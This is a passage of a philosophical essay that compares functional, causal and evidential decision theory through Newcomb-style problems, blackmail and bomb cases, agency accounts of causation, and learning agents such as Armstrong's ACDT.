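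The page describes the form of the calculation correctly. A follower of FDT sets one variable, leaves everything upstream unchanged and recalculates everything downstream. But the same calculation can be done on a graph whose arrows don't represent causes, so we also need to know what kind of dependence the arrows represent.

#### Can a function cause anything?

A physical disposition can cause a prediction in the ordinary way, because it exists before the prediction and the predictor examines it. A mathematical function does not exist at any particular time, and nothing happens to it. The computer that runs the function causes things, but running it is an event in the computer rather than a change in the function.

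MacDermott and colleagues say that a causal model must specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. We can measure f(x) by running the program, but it is much less clear how to intervene on it. If an engineer rewrites the program, the machine computes a different function, and f(x) is unchanged.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a randomized trial on similar agents could in principle estimate the effects of an act, if the predictor could not foresee which act each agent would be assigned. A similar trial could test dispositions by installing them at random before the predictor examines the agents. But no trial could assign different outputs to the same function on the same input.

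Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle whether the relation is causal. They explain FDT with the question "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?", but they introduce the term "subjunctive dependence" partly to distinguish the relation from causal dependence. Treating the two as distinct seems more accurate. Most pairs of calculators agree because of a shared history, but two calculators built by civilizations that had never been in contact would also agree about a sum if their designers had each got the arithmetic right. No event would need to have influenced both.

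#### Does the dependence run one way?

Philosophers usually assume that if one event causes another, the second does not also cause the first. Counterfactuals can hold in both directions. A follower of FDT who plays a prisoner's dilemma with her copy accepts "if I cooperated, my copy would cooperate", and she must also accept "if my copy cooperated, I would cooperate". If both sentences reported causal influence, each choice would influence the other.

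MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's. They mention in a note that the causation could be mutual, but they model the situation from one agent's point of view. The twin, reasoning in the same way, would draw the arrow in the opposite direction. Because the two players are in the same position, neither arrow can be correct while the other is mistaken, so the arrow must represent something other than ordinary causation.

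Putting the function above both players avoids this problem:

first player's act ← f(x) → second player's act

The arrows run one way, from f(x) to each computer's act. If a cosmic ray hits one computer and changes its act, f(x) and the other computer's act stay the same, so neither act influences the other. The first player can treat the second player's cooperation as settled by her choice only if she identifies her choice with f(x) instead of with what her own computer does. FDT is therefore still acausal in the standard sense.

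According to the Alignment Forum page, CDT recommends that Opus 4.6 defect against another instance of itself, even if it knows that most instances choose alike. The instances share learned parameters, and changing these before they were copied would change the behaviour of both instances by ordinary causation. But each instance chooses after the copying, when neither can make that change.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, raises a further difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Much of the paper, he observes, seems to be about what would happen if the agent did a given act. This would make FDT a special case of CDT as Gibbard and Harper or Joyce conceive it, with unusual views about which counterfactuals are true. He thinks a blackmail case rules out that interpretation. Under FDT, refusing to pay a blackmailer is good largely because,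 if the agent were going to refuse, nobody would have blackmailed her. In that scenario there is no demand for her to refuse. FDT therefore evaluates the refusal by a situation in which it never happens, which no account of what would happen *if she refused* could do.

Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say openly that the agent supposes a different output of the theory. The Alignment Forum's page in effect does this by locating the difference between FDT and CDT at the point of intervention. Its author also accepts that calling FDT a variant of CDT would confuse most people, because the two disagree about so many cases. Not all of FDT's allies want a causal theory. According to the page, Wei Dai, a major contributor to this family of theories, suspects that the best version might rest on an improved form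 of EDT.

### Supposing a different mathematical fact

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT relies on "impossible interventions", in which the agent's act changes while the output of her decision function does not. Schwarz denies that it does. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we naturally imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing. The predictor may then have been wrong about you.

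That answer is not available if the predictor correctly ran the same function on the same input yesterday. A follower of CDT could then suppose that a neuron misfires at the last moment, or that the predictor's computer made a mistake. If determinism is true, supposing this may require a different past or a small violation of the actual laws, which raises the problems described in the previous section, but it doesn't require different mathematics. Even in Gallow's theory, which keeps both the past and the laws, the agent never supposes the actual past, the actual laws and the different act all together.

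A follower of FDT cannot avoid the impossibility in this way. If f(x) is "take both boxes", no change in the past or the laws would make it "take one box". Schwarz raises several problems with supposing that f(x) is "take one box" when it isn't.

- Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction from it. If FDT's suppositions work like theirs, everything follows from them. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
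- The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic when she supposes a different output. Those elementary facts may imply that the supposition is false, so her revised probabilities would break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain.
- It is unclear what else changes. If she supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, she needs to know whether to keep its answers to other problems. If she doesn't keep them, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

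The philosopher William MacAskill raises another worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He asks readers to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He thinks its physics would have to be radically different, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, and that it might contain no atoms. Every option the agent doesn't choose would then lead to a worthless world.

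A defender of FDT can best reply that an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what f(x) is. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which outlines FDT's forerunner, accordingly uses a graph with variables for the unknown outputs of known computations. People reason similarly about ordinary arithmetic. Someone who has not added 6288 and 1048 can suppose that the answer is 7346 and conclude that two working calculators would both display 7346, without considering what would happen to atoms. She can reason well about the calculators without deriving the contradiction in her supposition, just as a follower of CDT can suppose a different choice without deriving a contradiction from the laws.

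This explains how an agent can entertain a false mathematical supposition, but it doesn't tell her which other facts to change. Nolan's impossible worlds, which Williamson and Sandgren used to defend CDT, might help if the nearest such world contained only one mathematical impossibility. But CDT's impossibility occurs only where and when the agent acts, while a different output of f would affect every system that computes f. A follower of FDT therefore needs a rule for identifying those systems and deciding what else to leave unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as an open problem, and the Alignment Forum's page still says most supporters think a completed theory would need a formal account of such suppositions.

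FDT's supposition therefore seems worse than CDT's. A follower of FDT can restore consistency only by replacing the supposition itself, whereas a follower of CDT can do so by also supposing a different past or different laws, although she may then have to accept some bad bets.

Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is an ordinary supposition, since there could be such agents, and it would still lead to one-boxing. But it is about only one agent. If she had been the cooperating kind, we can't infer that her copy would have been too, unless we reason back to a different common origin for both. The replacement therefore gives up either cooperation between copies or CDT's ban on backtracking.

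### Blackmail, a bomb and other predictors

The other disputes are about what FDT recommends. In Schwarz's blackmail case, you can avoid ruin by paying a dollar to a blackmailer who is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. You know you will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once you are being blackmailed. In another of his cases, someone would be miserable as a parent, but their father probably faced the same decision and used FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, this person might not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its follower has a worse life than a follower of CDT would.

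A reader called artifax replied in 2019 that if the predictions are perfect, the cases where FDT does badly cannot occur, and that if they are imperfect, such cases are rarer than the ones where it does well. Schwarz answered that he meant the predictions to be fallible. He accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to ask which theory does better across a wide range of problems, however they arose. He admitted he could not prove that this was the right test. He also thinks we can get many of FDT's benefits by changing what agents want. A follower of CDT who cares about her twin's prison sentence will cooperate, and one who is too proud to pay blackmailers will rarely be blackmailed.

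The LessWrong user dxu also replied that a person who seems to be facing a blackmailer may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. Her refusal would then help prevent the real blackmail. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

MacAskill's main example has higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to choose Right. She left a note saying she expected you to choose Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice affects no one else.

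FDT recommends Left. An agent whose rule is to take Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, while an agent whose rule is to take Right always loses $100. Left therefore has the better expected value unless burning is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. FDT violates his proposed principle that an agent who is certain of the outcome of every option should take the best one.

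This is a strong objection to FDT, but FDT reaches this verdict because it is updateless. An agent could intervene on her decision rule and then condition on what she observes, using E[U | do(R = r), what the agent observes]. The bomb would then be in Left whichever rule she considered, so she would take Right. She would also take both transparent boxes, but she could still take one box in the original problem, where she cannot see the contents.

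MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might check only where people come from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. The example needs some adjustment, since an agent who knows her own nationality would learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so EDT would recommend two-boxing too.

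Suppose instead that the predictor relies on a gene that the agent can't check. Half of all people have it, 90% of those who have it take one box, and 10% of the others do. The predictor fills the box for everyone with the gene. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. For an agent who sets her disposition or the output of her function, the probability of having the gene stays at 50%, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. MacAskill reports that Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, suggested defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing here. MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. This is a fair objection to anyone drawn to FDT because one-boxers end up richer. It has less force against someone who wanted to treat predictors and lesions differently,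 since this predictor's method is much more like a lesion.

But the line between the two is hard to draw. MacAskill imagines a physical process that makes people one-box and also puts money in their boxes. He then imagines that an unsophisticated agent observes the process and puts the money in. If we make this agent more sophisticated in tiny steps, one of those steps must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

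MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which systems run the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but different functions if it has the same meaning. He concludes that whether a predictor ran your algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret the symbols.

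A defender of FDT could answer that the foreign calculator's display carries the same information about the sum on either interpretation, so both calculators could count as depending on the sum. This would handle the minus sign, but it would make the relevant relation much broader than running the same function, and the defender would still need to say which of the many systems related to an agent's function in this way should count. Spohn's theory doesn't have this problem, because whether a predictor responded to your decision or to something else about you is an ordinary causal question.

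## Defining causation by what an agent can control or learn

CDT takes facts about causal influence as given and uses them to recommend acts. Some writers reverse this order and explain causal influence in terms of choice. On their view, A causes B, roughly, if bringing about A would be an effective way for a deliberating agent to bring about B. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes then could not work out what her choice affects before asking how to choose, because what it affects would depend on how she should choose.

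### Satan's coin

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues for a view of this kind by looking for an inconsistency in Lewis's views. Lewis thought that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have that same degree of confidence that it will happen. He made an exception for people who have information about the outcome itself. For example, if a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin landing tails, you should expect tails.

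In Price's example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. Satan, who has reliable news of the future, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails about 99% of the times you bet on it.

| | Heads | Tails | Value by the chances | Value by Satan's news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 | $25 | $49.50 |

By Lewis's exception, you should bet on tails. Now suppose you may also decline to bet, which pays nothing. Satan's news then concerns the probability of tails *given that you bet*. Lewis's version of CDT requires probabilities that do not depend on the act, and Price thinks the only one available is 50%, which favours heads. That leaves Lewis with three unattractive policies:

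- bet on heads in both versions, and ignore the crystal ball;
- bet on tails in both, and abandon CDT;
- switch from tails to heads when declining becomes possible, although nobody has any reason to decline.

Betting on tails in both versions is less of a problem for Lewis than this suggests. Let b be your confidence that you will bet. Your probability for heads is then 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b), and CDT recommends tails whenever this is below one third, which is true if b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, you should be nearly certain that you will take it, so CDT recommends tails. Price's argument therefore needs the further premise that a deliberating agent has no credences about her own acts, which Price accepts and Levi defended.

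His other version is harder for Lewis. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. If Lewis's dependency hypotheses are "heads" and "tails", the agent should take both boxes. But Lewis needs only one hypothesis for a chance event, here that the coin is fair, and the agent conditions on her act within that hypothesis. If she uses Satan's figures, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Price quotes a 1982 letter in which Lewis told Rabinowicz that it was "completely unclear" what conduct would be rational in such cases.

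### Causation as expert advice

Price adapts his remedy from the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on how evidence bears on the future. A rational person always defers to this expert, so a crystal ball can show her that she was wrong about the chances but can never give her a reason to disagree with them. Price proposes that causation is a similar expert on the evidence that acts provide. On his definition, B causally depends on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring A about would give B a different probability on the assumption that she does A.

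By this standard, the contents of Newcomb's opaque box depend causally on the choice if the choice is evidence about them from the agent's point of view, and the influence runs backwards in time. On this account, a one-boxer would have had $1,000 if she had taken both boxes, so she need not concede that she would have had $1,001,000. CDT and EDT then lead to the same choice.

Price expects specialists to dismiss this as a verbal trick. He answers that nothing important depends on the word "causation". Someone who prefers the ordinary notion of causation can keep it and allow exceptions to CDT, just as Lewis kept the ordinary notion of chance and allowed an exception for crystal balls. Price thinks it is rational to take one box either way. He objects only to keeping the ordinary notion and insisting it must always guide choice. He compares two-boxers who do this to someone who keeps betting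 on heads against Satan's advice, becomes poor, and complains that the game rewards irrational people.

Price acknowledges that the comparison is unfair in one respect. A two-boxer can tell a one-boxer who won a million dollars that she could have taken the other thousand too, but nobody can tell a person who won $50 by betting on tails that she would have won more with heads, since the coin landed tails. Price rejects the two-boxer's claim, but he needs his new definition to do so.

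### Choosing at random

In the smoking lesion case, the definition might seem to imply, absurdly, that a person can rid herself of a lesion by not smoking. Price replies that she would be mistaken to treat her own choice as evidence about the lesion. To distinguish this case from Newcomb's problem, he imagines assigning people to the options at random. If Newcomb's predictor can literally see the future, people assigned to take one box will still get rich. But people assigned to abstain from smoking will have the lesion as often as everyone else. Price therefore counts only the correlation in Newcomb's problem as causal, because it persists under random assignment.

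This test requires a deliberating agent to regard her act as if it were random. Price argues that she cannot treat her act as correlated with anything she could find out beforehand, because she could use the information to break the correlation. If she learned that a correlated event had happened, she could choose the act that usually goes with its absence.

The argument does not cover causes that she cannot discover. Price answers that if a correlation persists while she deliberates, it will also persist when she decides by tossing a coin, because tossing a coin is one way of deliberating. This doesn't seem to follow, since a gene that influenced how she weighs risks could be correlated with her ordinary choices but not with those she makes by tossing a coin.

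Price's test also favors taking both boxes in many versions of Newcomb's problem. He accepts that a realistic predictor, who extrapolates from people's psychology, would fail badly at predicting random choices, and he recommends taking both boxes against such a predictor. In the disposition model used earlier (A ← T → B), random assignment would reduce the match between act and contents from 99% to 50%. Price and CDT therefore agree about this model, and for similar reasons, since randomizing an act removes the influence of its usual causes, as an intervention does. Price also says that agents must see their own actions as "uncaused" while they deliberate. His account ties causation closely to evidence, but it doesn't support the critic who wanted the agent to reason back from her act to its causes.

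### Oracles, stickers and armour

Gallow denies that cases like Satan's coin call for a new account of causation. He defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge about the future that future events have caused, and supposes that it comes from a reliable oracle. In his simplest case, a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle has announced that it will land tails. If we weight the outcomes by their chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so CDT recommends it even though the agent knows she will lose.

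Gallow thinks the mistake is to use the chances. Betting doesn't affect the coin, so if the coin is going to land tails, it would still land tails if she bet. He therefore requires that when we suppose an act, we hold fixed every fact that is causally independent of it. The bet is then worth −$50. The same requirement removes the ambiguity in Price's version of Newcomb's problem. The coin would land the same way whichever boxes the agent took, so she should take both.

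Another of Gallow's cases tests Price's definition more directly. On Christmas Eve, two gifts are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and the oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will turn out to contain the toy. EDT recommends putting it on your own gift. John Roberts, from whom Gallow takes the structure of the case, concludes that doing so would *cause* Santa to have given you the toy, and Gallow reports that Price agrees.

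Under CDT, it doesn't matter where you put the sticker. Gallow defends this by imagining that your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own gift. You can see inside both gifts, and whichever one contains the toy, you will think she is wasting her money. He says the temptation to pay comes from confusing control over what to believe about the gifts with control over what is in them.

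There is also a statistical reason to side with Gallow. Suppose 100 families with such an oracle each toss a coin to decide where to put the sticker. In about 50 of them, the stickered gift will contain the toy, and only those families will hear the announcement that it does. Among those families, the sticker and the toy always go together, but among all 100, a child whose gift has the sticker gets the toy about half the time. The correlation exists only because we selected families by an announcement that depends on both the sticker and the toy. Random choice does not remove a correlation produced this way, so a correlation can survive random choice within a selected group even when neither thing influences the other.

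Foreknowledge can also hide influence. A pauper who must go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance if he spends his life savings on it. The oracle has told him that he will survive. If he trusts the oracle completely, his probability of surviving is the same whether or not he buys the armour. Price's definition then seems to imply that his survival does not depend on the armour, even if the armour stops a spear. Gallow holds that the pauper may well control whether he survives, since buying the armour could be what makes the prophecy true.

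CDT's own advice in this case is awkward. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 to the pauper and his savings are worth 1, and let c be his confidence that he will buy the armour. Gallow calculates:

- Buying: 9 + c
- Not buying: 11 − 9c

Under CDT, the pauper should buy the armour if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and otherwise keep his money. Gallow considers it a defect that CDT's advice can depend on an agent's forecast of his own choice. The same defect appears in Death in Damascus, so it is not limited to cases of foreknowledge. Price considers it an open puzzle whether someone who already knows the effect of an act is still choosing whether to bring it about.

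### Causation for a follower of EDT

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, arrives at a similar view without using oracles. People often object that EDT must be wrong because good decisions depend on the difference between causation and correlation. Christiano answers that a causal graph implies many facts about which things are evidence for which others, and that for a follower of EDT these facts are all that matters about causation when she chooses. He claims that EDT and CDT agree under two conditions:

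- the agent's beliefs contain every probabilistic independence that the graph implies, where the graph includes the agent and whatever computation produces her choice;
- she conditions on her act together with all the inputs to her decision.

The second condition matters most. All the arrows into a choice come from its inputs, so if the agent holds the inputs fixed, her choice is no further evidence about anything upstream. Conditioning on the choice then gives the same result as applying the do-operator. This is the tickle defence in terms of graphs. A commenter raised the familiar objection that an agent cannot condition on inputs she cannot observe.

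Another commenter objected that different graphs can imply the same independencies. A → B → C and A ← B ← C are an example, so beliefs about what is evidence for what cannot tell us which way the arrows run. Christiano replied that they can once the agent's own decision is in the graph. A barometer shows how this works. Records of air pressure and barometer readings do not by themselves show which affects the other. But if the agent can turn the needle by hand, there are two graphs to consider:

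- decision → reading → pressure
- decision → reading ← pressure

On the first, her decision to turn the needle is evidence about the pressure, but on the second it is not. The direction of causation therefore comes from choice, much as it does for Price.

Christiano accepts that EDT can disagree with CDT as philosophers usually understand it. He writes that if there are two identical agents, a follower of EDT would be inclined to say that logical facts about her decision "cause" physical facts elsewhere, while a follower of CDT would ignore those correlations. One commenter accused him of redefining the theories and compared this to writing "London" and "Paris" next to Berlin on a map. The accusation is only partly fair, because Christiano leaves both formulas unchanged and changes what counts as a causal arrow. But that change is enough to make a follower of CDT cooperate with her copy.

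A more serious objection is that agents also need causal knowledge about things they do not choose. A commenter distinguished causal knowledge about one's own decisions from causal knowledge about everything else, and pointed out that people have to decide what to investigate. An agent may want to know how two variables affect each other even if she can set neither. The comments also mention prediction markets, which can estimate how the economy will do if a government adopts some policy. Suppose governments adopt a stimulus mainly in recessions. The market may then forecast high unemployment given a stimulus, even if the stimulus would create jobs. A voter deciding whether to support the stimulus needs to separate its effect from governments' reasons for adopting it. She cannot do this by conditioning on the inputs to her own decision, because the misleading correlation comes from the inputs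 to the governments' decisions.

Price considers a related worry, that there were causes before there were agents. He agrees that there were, and compares them to chances, which existed before anyone had credences. A defender of his view could say that air pressure affects the weather because an agent who could set the pressure would have a way of changing the weather. This is plausible, but it requires the condition that she sets the pressure without also changing the weather by some other route, and that condition is itself causal. It is hard to see how an agency account could explain causation between things nobody controls without relying on such a condition.

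### Learning where the arrows go

An agent might also learn from experience what its choices affect. Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020), short for "(a)causal decision theory", describes such an agent. Like a follower of CDT, the agent removes the arrows into its decision. It considers adding arrows from the decision to every other variable in the graph, including variables that were settled earlier, and uses experience to judge which graph is most accurate. It then chooses the act with the best expected effects according to that graph. Armstrong concedes that the extra arrows may look "gratuitous and wrong", but he says the same of cutting the arrows into the decision, and thinks the additions undo some of the damage done by the cutting.

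The agent does not determine whether an added arrow represents backward causation, a predictor or something else. After playing Newcomb's game a few times and trying both options, it learns that the graph with an arrow from its choice to the prediction is more accurate, and takes one box. In the same way, it learns to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Armstrong designed the agent to imitate FDT without having to represent that two agents run the same procedure.

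A commenter under the post makes a similar claim about AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable pattern its experience might follow, gives simpler patterns more weight, and revises the weights as it learns. The commenter says that in repeated Newcomb problems, AIXI will learn to predict that one-boxing makes the money appear, and will take one box. The commenter suggests we might regard AIXI as following CDT, but with learned causal relations that differ from those of physics.

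We can work out how much experience this takes. Suppose an agent considers two graphs. On the first, an arrow runs from her act to the box, and the contents match her act 99% of the time. A match is a full box after one-boxing or an empty one after two-boxing. On the second, there is no arrow and the box is full half the time, so the contents match her act 50% of the time. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so five matches in a row multiply them by about 30. A mismatch divides them by 50.

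One-boxing is better by $979,000 if there is an arrow, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if there is none. So, as with the weight in Kment's mixed theory, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once her probability for the arrow is above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

| Initial probability of the arrow | Matches in a row before she takes one box |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 11 |
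| 1 in a billion | 21 |

So an agent who is almost certain that her choice cannot affect the opaque box will soon take only one box, provided that she considers no other explanation of the matches and her record includes both acts. If she has always taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty, the predictor may never fill it, whatever she chooses.

### The common cause that fits the same data

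The calculation leaves out the most likely explanation, that her disposition influences both her act and the prediction. A graph with this common cause fits a record of matches just as well as a graph with an arrow from act to box. The two graphs differ only in what they imply would happen if something the predictor cannot read, such as a well-hidden coin, selected her act.

| Graph | Matches when she chooses as usual | Matches when a hidden coin selects the act |
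|---|---|---|
| act → box | 99% | 99% |
| act ← disposition → box | 99% | 50% |
| no connection | 50% | 50% |

Suppose she starts with a probability of one in a million for the arrow and one in a hundred for the common cause. Each match favours both equally over the graph with no connection. However many matches she sees, the common cause will remain 10,000 times as probable as the arrow, so the arrow's probability can never reach 0.1%. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 on both the common-cause graph and the graph with no connection, so she will keep taking both boxes.

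Armstrong's agent seems to avoid this result only because it cuts the arrows into its decision before it compares graphs. Cutting them removes the common cause, so only an arrow out of the decision can represent the correlation. This is risky in medical cases. An agent that learned this way from other people's health records would apparently draw an arrow from smoking to cancer in the lesion case, and would give up smoking for no benefit.

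Selection can mislead it too. Armstrong applies his method to the honest but greedy predictor who writes to homeowners about termites. Among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. Armstrong expects the agent to learn eventually that paying has no effect on whether it has termites, and that its disposition to pay affects only whether the letter comes. This is correct, but to learn it the agent must also count the occasions when no letter arrives. Otherwise its data will resemble those of the families who heard about the sticker.

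Choosing by a hidden coin toss would help an agent work out whether her choice causes the prediction or the two share a common cause, although Price warns that such experiments are not foolproof. An unnoticed cause might influence both the coin and the prediction, or using a coin might itself change the outcome. Nozick's original predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. If the agent tossed a coin, her choice would match the box's contents only half the time, and she would learn little from this about her ordinary choices.

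### Whether a learned arrow is causal

A reader of *ACDT* doubted that causal structure was so flexible, and said he could more easily be persuaded that acausal decision theory was correct than that the causal structure was different. This seems the right reaction to an arrow based only on a record of ordinary choices. Such an arrow summarizes a correlation that a common cause could explain, so Spohn's term "shadow arrow" describes it more accurately than "causal".

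An arrow from the choice to the box would have a much better claim to be called causal if it also held when agents chose at random, in a record of every case rather than a selection. The agent could fill the box whenever she liked, however she chose, and nobody could identify a common cause. Physicists would want to know how this worked, but people often learn that one thing affects another long before they know how. Many two-boxers would then probably agree that the choice affects the box, and would take one box for ordinary causal reasons.

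Redefining causation does not tell an agent facing the usual predictor what to do. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that the same formula defines EDT's expected utility if we require the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, and CDT's if we require them to be causally independent. If causal independence just is probabilistic independence from the agent's point of view, the two requirements are the same. But a two-boxer can still ask whether to give a full box the same probability under both options, and she will still say yes.

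The sticker case supports the view that EDT and CDT disagree about how to choose, and not only about what causes what. Gallow uses it against Meek and Glymour, who thought that the two theories differed only over whether choices are interventions. Even if everyone agrees that placing the sticker is an intervention and that Santa packed the gifts yesterday, EDT still favours putting the sticker on your own gift after the oracle's announcement, and CDT is still indifferent. Defining "cause" so that the sticker counts as one would make the recommendations match, but only by building EDT's answer into the definition.
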